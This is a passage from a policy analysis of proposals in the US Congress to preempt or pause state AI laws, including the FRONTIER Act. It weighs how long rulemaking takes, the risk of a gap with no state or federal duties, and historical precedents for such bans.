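With a bar on state AI laws, Congress would be making states wait. The House draft of June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about risks, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

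Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said on 1 December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in three years, a rise of about 1,000-fold. At the older seven-month rate, it would rise 35-fold. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep subjects such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states.

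The record of the past three years supports him. A three-year ban on state AI development laws that began in December 2023 would only now be ending. It would have stopped California, New York and Illinois from passing their laws on the most powerful models, and Congress passed no general AI law in that time.

Schruers replied that the aim is a harmonised national approach, and that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". He worries that each state could define AI products differently, and that small firms would find this hardest. His association estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The argument for preemption is strongest for chatbots, because states are considering many different bills on them.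 It is weaker for the most powerful models, because the three states' laws conflict very little.

The case for pausing state AI laws also depends on what Congress does during the pause. AEI published an argument for a five-year moratorium on the grounds that it would let Congress study AI without pressure from a growing number of state laws. But pressure from state laws made car makers accept federal emission limits in the 1960s. A temporary ban can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Supporters of a moratorium cite the 1998 law as a precedent, but AI Frontiers objects that preemption normally replaces state laws with a federal standard instead of leaving a gap.

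Even if Congress passed good rules, developers could go through a period with neither state nor federal duties. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the detail to the Commerce Department, including the licensing of auditors. The stablecoin act of 2025 needed 18 months from signature to take effect. On the same timetable, a three-year bar on state rules, like the one in June's draft, would leave developers without either set of duties for the first 18 months. If the federal rules took four years, the average GAO found, the bar would end before the federal duties began. Congress could avoid this by starting the bar on the day the federal duties start.

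On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, released a revised outline that replaces the bar on state laws with a federal minimum, so stronger state laws would survive. Butler prefers this approach and wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. The change removes most of Fiefia's objection, but also most of what the industry wants, since companies would still face different rules in different states. The industry's support for any federal law may therefore weaken.

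The bill has little chance of passing before January, when the new Congress will have to start again. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 1 December, a Republican congressman counted ten legislative days left (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Broadband and AI Videos Coming Online*).

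States can lose time even when nothing bars them from legislating. Fiefia's bill on the most powerful models failed in the Utah Senate in 2026 after a letter from the Trump administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring it back in the coming session, so the letter delayed the bill by about a year.

### Reasons to doubt the planning figures

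Past lags may be a poor guide to future ones, because they cover only six technologies and vary widely. Utah took 17 months to respond to AI and Virginia took 18 for deepfakes, but New York took 77 for cryptocurrency. Politicians now pay far more attention to AI than they did to Bitcoin in 2009 or face-matching software in 2010, which should shorten the wait for a first law. It may not shorten the wait for the law's duties to take effect, because better-prepared opponents can delay them, as they did in Colorado.

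AI may also speed up government. Officials could use it to research hazards, draft rules and sort thousands of public comments. If AI halved the time that agencies take to publish a proposal, the average rule in GAO's sample would take about 34 months instead of 48. But agencies also wait for priorities, budgets and political approval, which software can't speed up, and companies can use the same tools to write longer objections. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, even large time savings would come too late. Illinois's first compulsory audits, for example, start in January 2028.

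A government can meet its planning figure and still make a bad rule. Colorado's first AI act went from introduction to signature in 37 days, and legislators spent the next two years undoing it. California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes was fully in force for 15 days before a judge blocked most of it. For the hacking agent, a law that binds developers in August 2027 but is struck down in court that October would protect people for less time than one that starts a year later and stays in force.
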